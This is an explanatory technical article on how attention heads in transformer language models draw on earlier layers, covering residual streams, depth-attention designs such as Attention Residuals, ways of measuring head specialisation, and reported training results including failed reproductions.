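# How attention heads in the same layer of a language model come to read from different earlier layers

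## What it means for an attention head to read from a layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer takes what earlier layers have computed about a token and adds something to it. Each layer also contains many attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from one token to another. One head may depend on something computed ten layers back, while another in the same layer depends mostly on which word the token is. How much heads differ in this way, and whether designers should build for it, became active research questions in 2026, when several groups published transformers with explicit connections between distant layers.

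The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. This is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" starts out the same beside "river" as beside "loan". The vector then passes through a series of transformer blocks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that each block's attention module brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward module, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes the current token's updated vector. After the last block, a final step converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Some papers use "layer" for the whole block and others for each module, so "sublayer" is a less ambiguous word for a single module.

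An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query. For that token and every earlier one, it multiplies the token's vector by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives a score. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and a fourth learned matrix maps the result back to the width of the token's vector. In Beckmann and Queloz's phrase "A scared, winged creature", a head at "creature" might have a query that matches the keys of adjectives, and so add information from "scared" and "winged" to the vector from which the model has to predict a verb.

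### The residual stream

Neither sublayer overwrites the token's vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. Write s₀ for the token embedding, s₁ for the output of the first attention module, s₂ for the output of the first MLP, and so on, and write hₜ for the input to sublayer t. Then:

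h₁ = s₀

h₂ = h₁ + s₁ = s₀ + s₁

h₃ = h₂ + s₂ = s₀ + s₁ + s₂

and in general hₜ = s₀ + s₁ + … + sₜ₋₁.

Each s is a source, meaning something a later sublayer can read from. Every source appears in the sum once, with a weight of one, whichever sublayer is reading. Under this rule, sublayer 40 cannot take more of s₃ and less of s₃₀.

Although every source has a weight of one, sources with larger entries change the sum more. A later sublayer can also cancel something an earlier one wrote by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. Most current models rescale the sum to a standard size before each sublayer uses it, but this multiplies all the sources by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

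### Attention over depth

In March 2026 the Kimi Team, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, proposed replacing those fixed ones with learned weights. Their report, *Attention Residuals* (2026), objects that an ordinary layer receives only a single compressed state in which all the earlier outputs are mixed together. In their design, AttnRes, each sublayer has one learned vector q, known as its pseudo-query, and computes its own input from the separate sources:

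αᵢ = exp(q · RMSNorm(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · RMSNorm(sⱼ))

h = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which prevents a source from getting a high score just because it is large. This mechanism, called depth attention, uses the same softmax as ordinary attention but applies it only over the sources at one token position. The query q is the same for every token, but the weights can still differ between tokens because the sources do.

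To illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose vectors have two entries, and the second block's attention module has the query q = (1.5, −0.5) and three sources to read.

| Source | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (7, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| First attention output | (1, 3) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| First MLP output | (2, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

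For the embedding, the root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, so RMSNorm gives (1.4, 0.2), and the dot product with q is 2.1 − 0.1 = 2. The other two scores are computed the same way. The exponentials of the three scores add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The module's input is then 0.665 × (7, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 3) + 0.245 × (2, 2), or about (5.2, 1.4). An ordinary transformer would use the plain sum, (10, 6). Because the module rescales its input, the proportion between the entries is what matters. The second entry is 60% of the first in the plain sum and about 27% in the depth-attention read.

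If the three scores had been equal, each weight would have been one third and the result would have been (3.3, 2), which points in the same direction as the plain sum. AttnRes models start training with equal scores because the Kimi Team initializes every query to zero. Any preference among depths therefore comes from training.

The full version of the design has to keep every earlier output available to every later sublayer. In large models, which run across many machines, this takes memory and communication. Block AttnRes reduces both by grouping consecutive sublayers. Within a group, the outputs are added with weight one, as in an ordinary transformer. The softmax runs over the embedding, the sums of the finished groups, and the partial sum of the group in progress. (These groups are also called "blocks" in the literature, but they are different from transformer blocks.) The largest model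 in *Attention Residuals* has 54 sublayers in groups of six, which makes nine groups and, with the embedding, ten sources.

Moonshot AI has since used the design in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company announced on its product site in July (Kimi, 2026). Su (2026) reports in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* that Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups, so a read weighs at most nine sources. Each group has about a dozen layers, and each layer has an attention module and an MLP, so a high weight on one group doesn't show which of its roughly two dozen sublayers mattered.

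These weights can also favour some layers over others when the query has learned nothing. The released code for Block AttnRes adds a learnable bias to the score of the group in progress. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) points out that with the query at zero and a positive bias, the softmax produces a fixed schedule of weights that favours recent material. In a Block AttnRes model trained from scratch, however, the same tests found three localised patterns with causal effects. The weights can therefore be meaningful, but checking whether they are requires intervening on the model.

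### Three senses of "reading from a layer"

"A head reads from layer 5" can describe three different mechanisms, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

An attention head in an ordinary transformer reads by direction. Its query, key and value matrices respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to others, so what it extracts depends on which earlier sublayers wrote along the directions it responds to. Setting aside the common rescaling factor, the contributions can be separated because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so W(s₀ + s₁ + s₂) = Ws₀ + Ws₁ + Ws₂. For example, suppose two heads read the three vectors from the table, and each head's value matrix has a single row. Head A has the row (1, −1) and gets 6 from the embedding, −2 from the attention output and 0 from the MLP output. Head B has the row (1, −7) and gets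 0, −20 and −12. Although both heads receive the same sum, (10, 6), with every source at weight one, head A draws mostly on the embedding and head B gets nothing from it.

Real heads have more room for this than a two-number example suggests. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head often works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands. They call it composition when a head reads what an earlier head wrote. *BellowsKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the keys and values that a model stores, found that neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, but that the cosine similarity between their keys is close to zero, and likewise for their values. The difference comes from the projection matrices. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the layers read from different depths, because two layers could extract the same content from the same sources and express it in different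 coordinates.

A routing head reads using explicit weights over depth. The term comes from *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (MHAR; Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026), which splits the AttnRes query and the sources into slices and gives each slice its own softmax over the sources. The name is misleading because a routing head is not an attention head. MHAR joins the slices back into one full-width vector, and every attention head in the module computes its queries, keys and values from that whole vector. Attention head 3, for example, has no special tie to routing head 3. Its own matrices determine how it mixes the outputs of all the routing heads.

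A model can also use separate depth reads for different purposes. *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a model that reads from earlier layers twice before each attention module, once for the queries and keys and once for the values. The layers that determine which tokens a head attends to can then differ from the layers that supply the information it carries over. But all the heads in the module share both reads, and the attention over tokens is then computed as usual.

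In the remaining sense of reading from a layer, an attention head directly uses keys or values that an earlier layer computed. The simplest case is cross-layer sharing, which engineers use to save memory. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the later layer keeps its own queries and softmax and reuses only the stored keys and values. In the notation of *KV-Pipe* (2026), layer ℓ replaces its own K and V with those of an earlier layer τ(ℓ). The designer fixes τ(ℓ) in advance, and nothing the heads learn or compute changes it.

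Other designs let training decide which layers each head reads from. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) gives every head a learned weight for each key-value head in its own layer and all earlier layers. The head attends to the weighted mixture at every token up to the current one. These weights can be negative, and they are the same for every input once training ends. *Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single softmax over the current layer's keys and those from earlier layers, each with its own value. The weights therefore vary with the input, and a key from layer 5 competes directly with a key from a neighbouring word. The earlier layers' keys and values come only from the token's own position, so the head cannot use them to look up what layer 5 computed about a different word.

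An AttnRes model combines these mechanisms. Depth attention first forms the mixture, and each attention head then reads that mixture by direction. If head B from the example above receives the depth-attention input instead of the plain sum, it still gets nothing from the embedding, even though the embedding has by far the largest weight, 0.665. The depth weights describe what a sublayer receives, and the heads inside it can use that input very differently.

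### Where a head sits and what it reads

A head's depth does not determine which earlier layers it reads from. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, says that the queries, keys and values in self-attention all come from the output of the previous layer. That output is a running total of the embedding and every contribution so far, so a head in block 20 can depend almost entirely on the embedding even though it receives its input from block 19.

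A head's position in the stack limits how late a layer it can read from, but doesn't determine which of the earlier layers it uses. As Beckmann and Queloz note, an ordinary head at layer 3 can draw on the streams of earlier tokens only as they stand at layer 3. If the model computes something about an earlier word at layer 10, the layer-3 head cannot use it and may have to compute the same thing separately.

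The dispute is over whether all the heads in a layer should work from one depth profile, meaning one list of how much to take from each source, or whether they need several. The Kimi Team argues that one profile per layer is enough, because "when a layer's output is relevant, it is relevant as a whole". Luo and colleagues argue that different parts of the vector are best taken from different layers, and that a single profile forces a compromise between them. A third answer, which follows from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 account, is that the directions an ordinary attention head reads already determine which depths it draws from, whatever profile the layer as a whole may have.

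## What averaging over heads can hide

Whether one depth profile per layer is enough depends on how much the heads in that layer differ. Averaging over the heads hides these differences, because very different sets of heads can have the same average profile.

A head's depth profile gives each source a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to one. For a routing head, the softmax weights already have this form. An ordinary attention head has no weights over depth, so its profile has to come from the size of what its matrices extract from each source. In the previous section's example, head A got 6, −2 and 0 from the embedding, the attention output and the MLP output. Dropping the signs and dividing by the total of 8 gives the profile (0.75, 0.25, 0). Head B got 0, −20 and −12, so the same steps give (0, 0.625, 0.375).

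A pooled profile averages these shares source by source. Head A takes three quarters of its input from the embedding, and head B takes none. Their pooled profile is (0.375, 0.4375, 0.1875), which gives the layer an embedding share of more than a third and hides the difference between the two heads.

The problem is starker with four heads that each specialise in a different source:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Effective number of sources |
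|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| Head 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| Head 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.80 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

Four indifferent heads, each with 0.25 on every source, would have exactly the same average.

### Breadth and disagreement

The last column of the table comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a profile is:

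H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number of sources = exp(H(p))

A head that reads k sources equally has an entropy of ln k and an effective number of k, so a head that reads a single source has an entropy of 0 and an effective number of 1. Each specialised head in the table has an entropy of 0.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which gives an effective number of exp(0.59), or 1.80. The average over heads has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which gives an effective number of 4.

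Su applies this measure to AttnRes models with 24 layers. The last depth read in the model had an effective number of 19.02 when every sublayer was a separate source, and 3.62 when the sublayers were in eight groups. Relative to the number of sources available, 49 in the first model and nine in the second, the two reads were about equally selective, each using about 40%. A narrower read isn't necessarily better. Su also trained versions that compute the scores from only some of each source's entries. In the model with eight groups, using 64 entries instead of all 1,024 broadened the last read to 5.47 effective sources, and validation loss fell from 2.974 to 2.945. With every sublayer as a separate source, going from 16 entries to 512 narrowed the read from 44.57 to 29.85, and loss also fell.

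The gap between 1.80 and 4.00 in the table has an exact explanation. Write p̄ for the average of m heads' profiles. Then:

H(p̄) = (1/m) Σₕ H(pₕ) + JS

JS = (1/m) Σₕ Σᵢ pₕᵢ ln(pₕᵢ / p̄ᵢ)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the heads' profiles are from their average. The identity follows from splitting the logarithm ln(pₕᵢ/p̄ᵢ) in its definition into ln pₕᵢ − ln p̄ᵢ. Averaged over heads, the first term gives minus the heads' average entropy. In the second, averaging pₕᵢ over heads gives p̄ᵢ, so the term becomes the entropy of the average. JS is therefore the entropy of the average minus the heads' average entropy. The identity gives 1.39 = 0.59 + 0.80 for the four specialised heads and 1.39 = 1.39 + 0 for four indifferent heads.

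Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. For the specialised heads, this product is 1.80 × 2.22 = 4.00. The pooled profile therefore looks broad partly because each head reads from 1.80 effective sources and partly because the layer contains the equivalent of 2.22 distinct profiles.

Anyone who publishes a pooled profile should therefore report the divergence beside it. The pooled profile determines only the sum of the two terms, so a reader needs to subtract the divergence to find how broad the heads are on average. The divergence is zero only when all the heads have the same profile, and it can't exceed ln m for m heads, which is 1.39 nats for four heads and 0.69 for two. It doesn't show which heads differ. One unusual head alongside fifteen identical ones can produce the same figure as a mild spread across all sixteen.

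*Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* reports a divergence of this kind between its query-key read and its value read. Averaged over layers, it was 0.218 nats in models with 120 million parameters and 0.215 in models with 343 million. For comparison, the divergence would be about 0.22 if one read put weights of 0.82 and 0.18 on two sources and the other read swapped those weights. The heads share both reads, so the reported figures measure a difference between roles, not between heads.

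### Averaging over tokens

Depth-attention weights change from token to token, and the same identity holds with tokens in place of heads. Suppose a single head puts 0.85 of its weight on one of four sources at each token, and each source gets that weight for a quarter of the tokens. Because the head switches between sources, its average profile is 0.25 everywhere, with an effective number of 4.00, although the effective number on any one token is only 1.80.

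To avoid this, Su calculates the effective number for each token and then averages the results over a million tokens of held-out text. Heatmaps usually average the weights themselves. Su warns that the heatmaps in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* don't show how the model routes single tokens, and the heatmaps in the Kimi Team's original report are also averaged over tokens.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) gives a more detailed picture of a model with ten billion parameters. It separates the reads before attention modules from those before MLPs, and it shows each of the model's parallel streams, which have their own depth weights. The streams favour different sources, which a single pooled map would have hidden. The reads before attention modules look broader than those before MLPs. But the paper averages the weights over tokens from several passages, so the reads could look broader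 because they are broad on each token or because they are narrow but switch sources more often from token to token.

Averaging over tokens can also make two different heads look identical. Suppose a text has equally many nouns and verbs, and two heads choose between two sources:

| | Nouns | Verbs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Head B | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

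The divergence between the two averages is zero, but on every token the divergence between the heads is 0.37 nats, more than half the maximum for two heads. Measuring the divergence between heads on each token and then averaging over tokens avoids this mistake.

### Two measured cases

Researchers have found real models in which figures for a whole layer, or for all heads together, conceal large differences between heads. Of the two cases below, one concerns what heads output and what depends on that output, and the other concerns which token positions they attend to. These cases make it more plausible that heads also differ in the depths they read from, but they don't show it, because neither concerns depth.

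In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers of 16 attention heads. They wanted to replace most of its attention with a kind that needs less computation, and had to find out which parts could be replaced. When they compared the full outputs of the layers, similarity declined smoothly with the distance between layers, leaving no obvious place to divide the layers into groups. When they compared the outputs of heads within a layer, similarities varied widely, and in most layers at least one pair of heads was nearly orthogonal (a cosine similarity close to zero). These pairs are weaker evidence of differences between heads than they may seem, because a layer with 16 heads has 120 pairs, and unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually close to orthogonal anyway.

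Their causal test is more convincing. The model had to retrieve a value, such as a number, from a long text. The researchers replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with the output it produced when the text contained a different value, and measured how far this moved the model away from the right answer. Of the heads tested, 29 each accounted for at least 1% of the effect of changing the text itself, while 407 each accounted for less than 0.5%. Ten layers contained heads from both groups. The Gini coefficient of head importance within a layer averaged 0.622 and reached 0.915 in the most uneven layer. This coefficient is 0 when all heads matter equally and 0.94 when only one of sixteen matters.

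These differences affected how well the finished models performed. When a quarter of the heads kept full attention, choosing those heads at random within each layer gave a score of 87.07% on a simple retrieval test. Choosing the most important heads in each layer gave 91.13%, and choosing the most important heads across the whole network gave 98.70%.

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 models. For each document, they built a table with one row per head and one column per token. Each entry is the head's attention to that token, averaged over the attending positions and multiplied by the size of what the head writes from the token. They then collapsed the table in two ways.

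Combining the heads gives a profile with one number per token, and this profile is much the same in every model. Each model's profile had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and of 0.02 with the consensus on a different document. Adding up the tokens instead gives each head's share of the total, which differs between models. A model's shares on one half of the documents correlated at 0.99 with its shares on the other half, but between models of different architectures the correlation was only 0.37. So models can have closely matching profiles when averaged over heads, even though the total is divided quite differently among their heads.

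The shares measure how much each head writes, not which tokens it reads from, so they are not per-head profiles in this section's sense. Each head's attention weights add up to one at every position, so all the shares would be equal without the adjustment for size.

### Telling specialisation from noise

The opposite error is to see specialisation where there is none. Divergence can't be negative, so when the heads don't really differ, chance can only raise the measured value. Suppose each of 16 heads reads from one of nine sources at each token, with the same probabilities for every head, and a researcher counts the sources over 100 tokens. The counts will differ by chance, and the measured divergence will average about 0.04 nats, although the true value is zero. With 1,000 tokens it falls to about 0.004. But tokens from the same passage are not independent, so a long text may provide far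 fewer independent observations than it has tokens. Researchers may also be tempted to display the most distinctive of several hundred heads, which will look distinctive partly by chance.

Heads with random queries would also have different profiles, because each random query happens to match some sources better than others. This is another source of false positives, and more text can't remove it. A random-query null measures how large these differences are. The researcher replaces each trained query with a random vector of the same length and repeats the calculation. The lengths have to match because a longer query widens the gaps between scores. In the three-source example from the previous section, doubling the query's length without changing its direction raises the embedding's weight from 0.665 to 0.867. Luo and colleagues use a null of this kind for MHAR's routing heads and repeat the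 measurement on separate text.

Repeating a measurement on separate text shows whether a head's profile belongs to the head or to the passage. Maiorca and colleagues do this for token attention by comparing two halves of their documents. But their work also shows that a stable measurement can be useless for its purpose. They wanted to decide how many stored keys and values each head should keep when memory is short, and they tried two sets of allowances, both based on attention profiles that were stable across documents. Allowances based on attention while reading a text did consistently worse than an existing method with no fixed allowances. Allowances based on attention while repeating the text back did much better. With these and an eightfold reduction in memory, Qwen3-8B scored 91.8 on a long-context test, against 72.8 with the existing method.

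The last safeguard is to train the model several times from different random seeds, because a single run can't show whether a divergence that developed in training would develop again. *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* reports five runs at each model size. The divergence between the query-key read and the value read averaged about 0.22 nats, and its standard deviation across runs was small, at 0.015 nats for the smaller models and 0.028 for the larger. These two reads are easy to compare across runs because they have the same jobs in each, but head 3 in one run has no particular connection to head 3 in another. Researchers who compare heads across seeds therefore have to match them by what they do, or compare something that doesn't depend on their numbering, such as the divergence of the whole layer.

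### Weight is not contribution

Even a reliable difference in depth weights can be misleading, because a source's weight isn't the same as its effect. One reason is that sources differ in length. AttnRes normalises the sources only to score them, and the formula in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) shows that it then mixes them at their original size. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) calls this arrangement address-content coupling, since the same vector determines its own weight and supplies the content. In the earlier example, multiplying each weight by the length of its source gives:

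| Source | Weight | Length | Weight × length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.665 | 7.07 | 4.70 | 0.83 |
| First attention output | 0.090 | 3.16 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| First MLP output | 0.245 | 2.83 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

Grouping sublayers makes this worse because, as Su notes, the outputs within a group can reinforce or cancel one another. Six outputs of length 1 add up to a vector of length 6 if they all point the same way, about 2.4 if they are at right angles to one another, and as little as 0 if they cancel. The same weight on the group would therefore represent a contribution of a different size in each case.

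Sources can also overlap in direction. If two sources were identical, a head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would receive the same input as one with 0.2 and 0.8, although the divergence between their weights would be 0.19 nats. Overlap also flattens profiles. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) compared reads over the running total after each sublayer with reads over what each sublayer had added. Neighbouring totals share most of their content, and in deep layers the largest weight was about 0.2 with the totals and about 0.6 with the separate additions.

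Some sources may receive a large weight whatever the input. In ordinary attention, many heads put a large weight on the first token of a text regardless of what it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) found something similar over depth in an AttnRes model with 56 sublayers. The most heavily weighted source received 0.643 of the weight on average, compared with 0.245 if each sublayer had spread its weight evenly. Most of the total weight went to the group in progress (0.42) and the token embedding (0.26), and the paper compares the embedding's role to that of the first token. Some of that 0.42 may come from the built-in bias towards the group in progress rather than from content.

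A softmax encourages sinks because its weights have to add up to one, even when none of the sources is useful to a sublayer. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes a modified softmax with an explicit null option that lets the weights add up to less than one. Without this option, a shared sink will make heads look more alike than they are. If every head puts 0.6 on the same source, the divergence is only 0.4 times what it would be over the remaining sources alone. The divergence for the four specialised heads from the start of this section would then be 0.32 nats instead of 0.80, so it helps to report it both with and without the suspected sink.

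Measuring what a head extracts from each source, instead of only the source's depth weight, corrects for some of this. In an AttnRes model, that means multiplying each source by its depth weight and by the head's own matrix, then taking the length of the result. Maiorca and colleagues tested the equivalent step for token attention in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared attention with how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in each input token. The correlation was 0.534 for plain attention weights and 0.635 after weighting by the size of what each head writes.

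Lengths still don't show cancellation. Head A gets 6 from the embedding and −2 from the attention output, so the embedding contributes more than the total of 4. A head may also extract something large that later layers override. Tan and colleagues make this point about attention patterns, which is why they replaced head outputs instead of only observing them. The equivalent test for depth would replace one source for one head only and measure how the model's predictions change. Other heads can compensate for the loss, so Tan and colleagues held all later attention outputs fixed while they tested each head.

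## The case for one depth profile per layer

The Kimi Team argues that a sublayer should give each source a single weight, because a relevant output is "relevant as a whole", so one query per sublayer is enough. When the team gave separate slices of the vector their own weights, a small model performed slightly worse, possibly because of how transformers store information.

Sublayers write information along directions, and a direction usually involves many entries of the vector. Suppose an early layer writes one feature as (1, 1), and a different feature uses the direction (1, −1). A single weight of 0.5 turns the first into (0.5, 0.5), which is weaker but has the same direction. Separate weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two entries turn it into (0.9, 0.1), which equals 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1). A head that responds to the second feature now picks up a signal that no layer wrote. One weight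 per source can't cause this interference. This is a reason to expect separate weights to do worse, but a model trained with them from the start might learn to keep each feature within entries that share a weight, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

Heads that share a profile can still extract different things, because each applies its own matrices to the mixture. The Kimi Team's view therefore requires only that one mixture serves all the heads well enough.

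Using a single query also adds little overhead. Kimi K3 stores 187 queries of 7,168 numbers each, about 1.3 million of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The queries don't depend on the input, so all the sublayers in a group can score the finished groups together, and the hardware loads each stored sum once per group instead of once per sublayer. Only the group in progress needs a separate step at each sublayer. For a model with 128 sublayers in eight groups, *Attention Residuals* calculates memory traffic of 5.5 vectors per sublayer, compared with 3 for the plain residual and 34 for a rival design with four parallel residual streams. The measured overhead was under 4% in training across many machines and under 2% in typical inference.

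Computing the query from the current token would lower loss a little further, from 1.737 to 1.731 in a 16-block model. But it would also add a large matrix to every sublayer and prevent the reads from sharing memory access in this way.

Overhead is a strong argument against giving every attention head its own full-width query, but a much weaker one against MHAR, which splits the existing query into slices and so adds no query parameters. The Kimi Team's case against MHAR depends on whether different parts of the vector benefit from different sources.

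### The pattern that one query learns

*Attention Residuals* maps the learned weights, averaged over tokens, in a model with 16 transformer blocks, each with one attention module and one MLP. One map covers the full design, and another covers a version with eight groups.

Most sublayers put their largest weight on the output immediately before them. The token embedding keeps some weight at every depth, especially in the reads before attention modules. Those reads are also broader on average, while the reads before MLPs concentrate on recent outputs. The Kimi Team explains this difference by saying that attention modules route information between layers and MLPs work locally. If so, a transformer block needs two depth profiles, one for attention and one for the MLP. AttnRes provides both by giving each sublayer its own query.

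A few blocks depart from this pattern. Block 4 puts unusual weight on very early sources, although it can read from at most seven earlier sublayers. In the grouped version, blocks 15 and 16, the last two in the model, read from much earlier groups.

Distant sources matter, even though the averaged map has a strong diagonal and gives them little weight. In another of the team's experiments, a version that could read only the embedding and the last eight outputs had a loss of 1.764, barely better than the plain residual's 1.766. With access to every earlier output, loss fell to 1.737, so almost all of the improvement depended on the distant sources.

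The ten-billion-parameter model in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* shows a similar pattern. It has 15 transformer blocks, eight groups and four parallel streams. Its maps have a band near the diagonal, for the current or most recent group, and vertical bands where many layers read from the same source. The vertical bands differ between streams, so a single query would have to average over those differences or match one stream's pattern.

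That comparison exposes a limit of the Kimi Team's maps. Each sublayer in AttnRes has one query, so by construction it has one profile per token. A map of its weights therefore can't show whether its heads would have learned different profiles if they had separate queries. The multi-stream model could learn several profiles and did, but its streams are not attention heads. Different profiles can also exist without being useful enough to justify the extra resources they require.

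### What depth attention gains

A stronger argument for the single profile is that it works well. The Kimi Team trained models of five sizes, with 194 to 528 million active parameters (those used for any one token). At each size, they trained a plain-residual version and two AttnRes versions, all with settings chosen to suit the plain one. AttnRes had the lower loss at every size.

The team then fitted curves to the results, with C standing for training compute in PFLOP/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second, sustained for a day):

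plain residual: loss = 1.891 × C^(−0.057)

Block AttnRes: loss = 1.870 × C^(−0.058)

At C = 5.6, the fitted curves give a loss of 1.714 for the plain residual and 1.692 for AttnRes. To reach 1.692, the plain residual would need more compute by a factor of (1.714/1.692)^(1/0.057), or about 1.25, so the team claims that AttnRes matches a plain residual trained with 25% more compute. The curves cover a modest range of sizes, but a separate sweep supports the claim. The team trained 25 combinations of depth, width and number of heads at a fixed compute budget, and AttnRes had the lower loss in all 25, by 0.019 to 0.063.

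Only part of this gain comes from choosing sources separately for each token. In the 16-block model, replacing the query with learned weights that are the same for every token gave a loss of 1.749, which keeps more than half of the improvement over 1.766. Putting all 32 sublayers in one group, so that the only separate source was the embedding, gave 1.757, which keeps nearly a third.

Depth attention also changes training. In the plain model, the running total grows with depth, so later layers have to write larger outputs to have any influence. Block AttnRes starts a new sum in each group, which keeps the outputs bounded and spreads the gradients more evenly over the layers. Some of the gain may come from this steadier training, and that part would be little evidence of how many profiles a layer needs.

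The largest comparison used a model with 48 billion parameters, of which three billion are active, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. AttnRes scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other.

| Benchmark | Plain residual | AttnRes |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 79.6 | 82.5 |
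| TriviaQA | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The Kimi Team points out that the largest gains are on multi-step problems, where later layers can build on particular earlier results. The 7.5-point difference on GPQA needs some caution because the test has only 198 questions, so it amounts to about 15 questions. The consistency of the gains across benchmarks is more persuasive than the size of any one of them.

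Yandex, the Russian technology company, found a similar improvement with its own data and code. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), it reports that Block AttnRes lowered loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores rose by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro in Russian and English, 4.9 points on a test of school mathematics problems, and 4 to 5 points on several educational benchmarks. These gains matter because Yandex found that loss on held-out training documents predicted benchmark rankings poorly, with an agreement score of only 42%. The company used AttnRes in its final model, which has 80 billion parameters and 48 transformer blocks, whose sublayers form 12 groups of eight.

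Moonshot AI worked at a much larger scale with Kimi K3. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka summarises the company's findings as small but consistent improvements in validation loss and benchmark results, with about 4% higher training costs and 2% higher inference costs. The company released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. The main change Raschka describes is a new attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers, and the notes mention no change to the residual connections.

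### Two failures to reproduce the gain

The clearest contrary result comes from Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), they tested 19 changes to the transformer against one baseline, with the same data and training settings. They trained the baseline from three random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. Its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

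AttnRes scored 42.2%, which is 29.5 standard deviations below the baseline. Its validation loss was 2.8165, compared with 2.4890 for the baseline. At three billion parameters, it scored 43.2% against the baseline's 49.9%. Chance can't explain gaps of this size. But the increase in loss is about five times the largest gain in the Kimi Team's sweep of 25 configurations, so the result looks more like a training failure than a small benefit that disappeared under stricter testing.

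Zhao and colleagues say that their code matches the Kimi Team's design line by line, but their formula, unlike the Kimi Team's, divides each score by the square root of the vector's width, a factor of about 45 for their smaller model. The same change to a query therefore moves the scores about 1/45 as much. The optimiser, AdamW, doesn't compensate, because its steps hardly depend on the overall scale of the gradient. The queries also start from small random values instead of zero, but this probably matters little, because after the division the starting scores are only about 0.02 from zero and the weights are almost equal.

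Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on larger mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. This can't be the whole explanation, because Su found a gain in a half-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Its loss was 2.997 with the plain residual and averaged 2.973 over three runs with AttnRes.

*Delta Attention Residuals* reports another failure, again with the researchers' own version of AttnRes. This version did better than the plain residual in models with 220 and 533 million parameters, but slightly worse in another model of about half a billion and clearly worse at around one billion and at 7.6 billion.

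| Comparison | Parameters | Plain residual | AttnRes | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention Residuals*, grouped | 436M active | 1.766 | 1.746 | −0.020 |
| *Attention Residuals*, grouped | 528M active | 1.719 | 1.693 | −0.026 |
| Su, grouped | 0.5B | 2.997 | 2.973 | −0.024 |
| *Delta Attention Residuals* | 533M | 3.466 | 3.458 | −0.008 |
| *Delta Attention Residuals* | 1.04B | 3.391 | 3.458 | +0.067 |
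| *Delta Attention Residuals* | 7.6B | 2.858 | 2.922 | +0.064 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2B | 2.489 | 2.817 | +0.328 |

Only the last column is comparable between studies, because they used different text and tokenizers.

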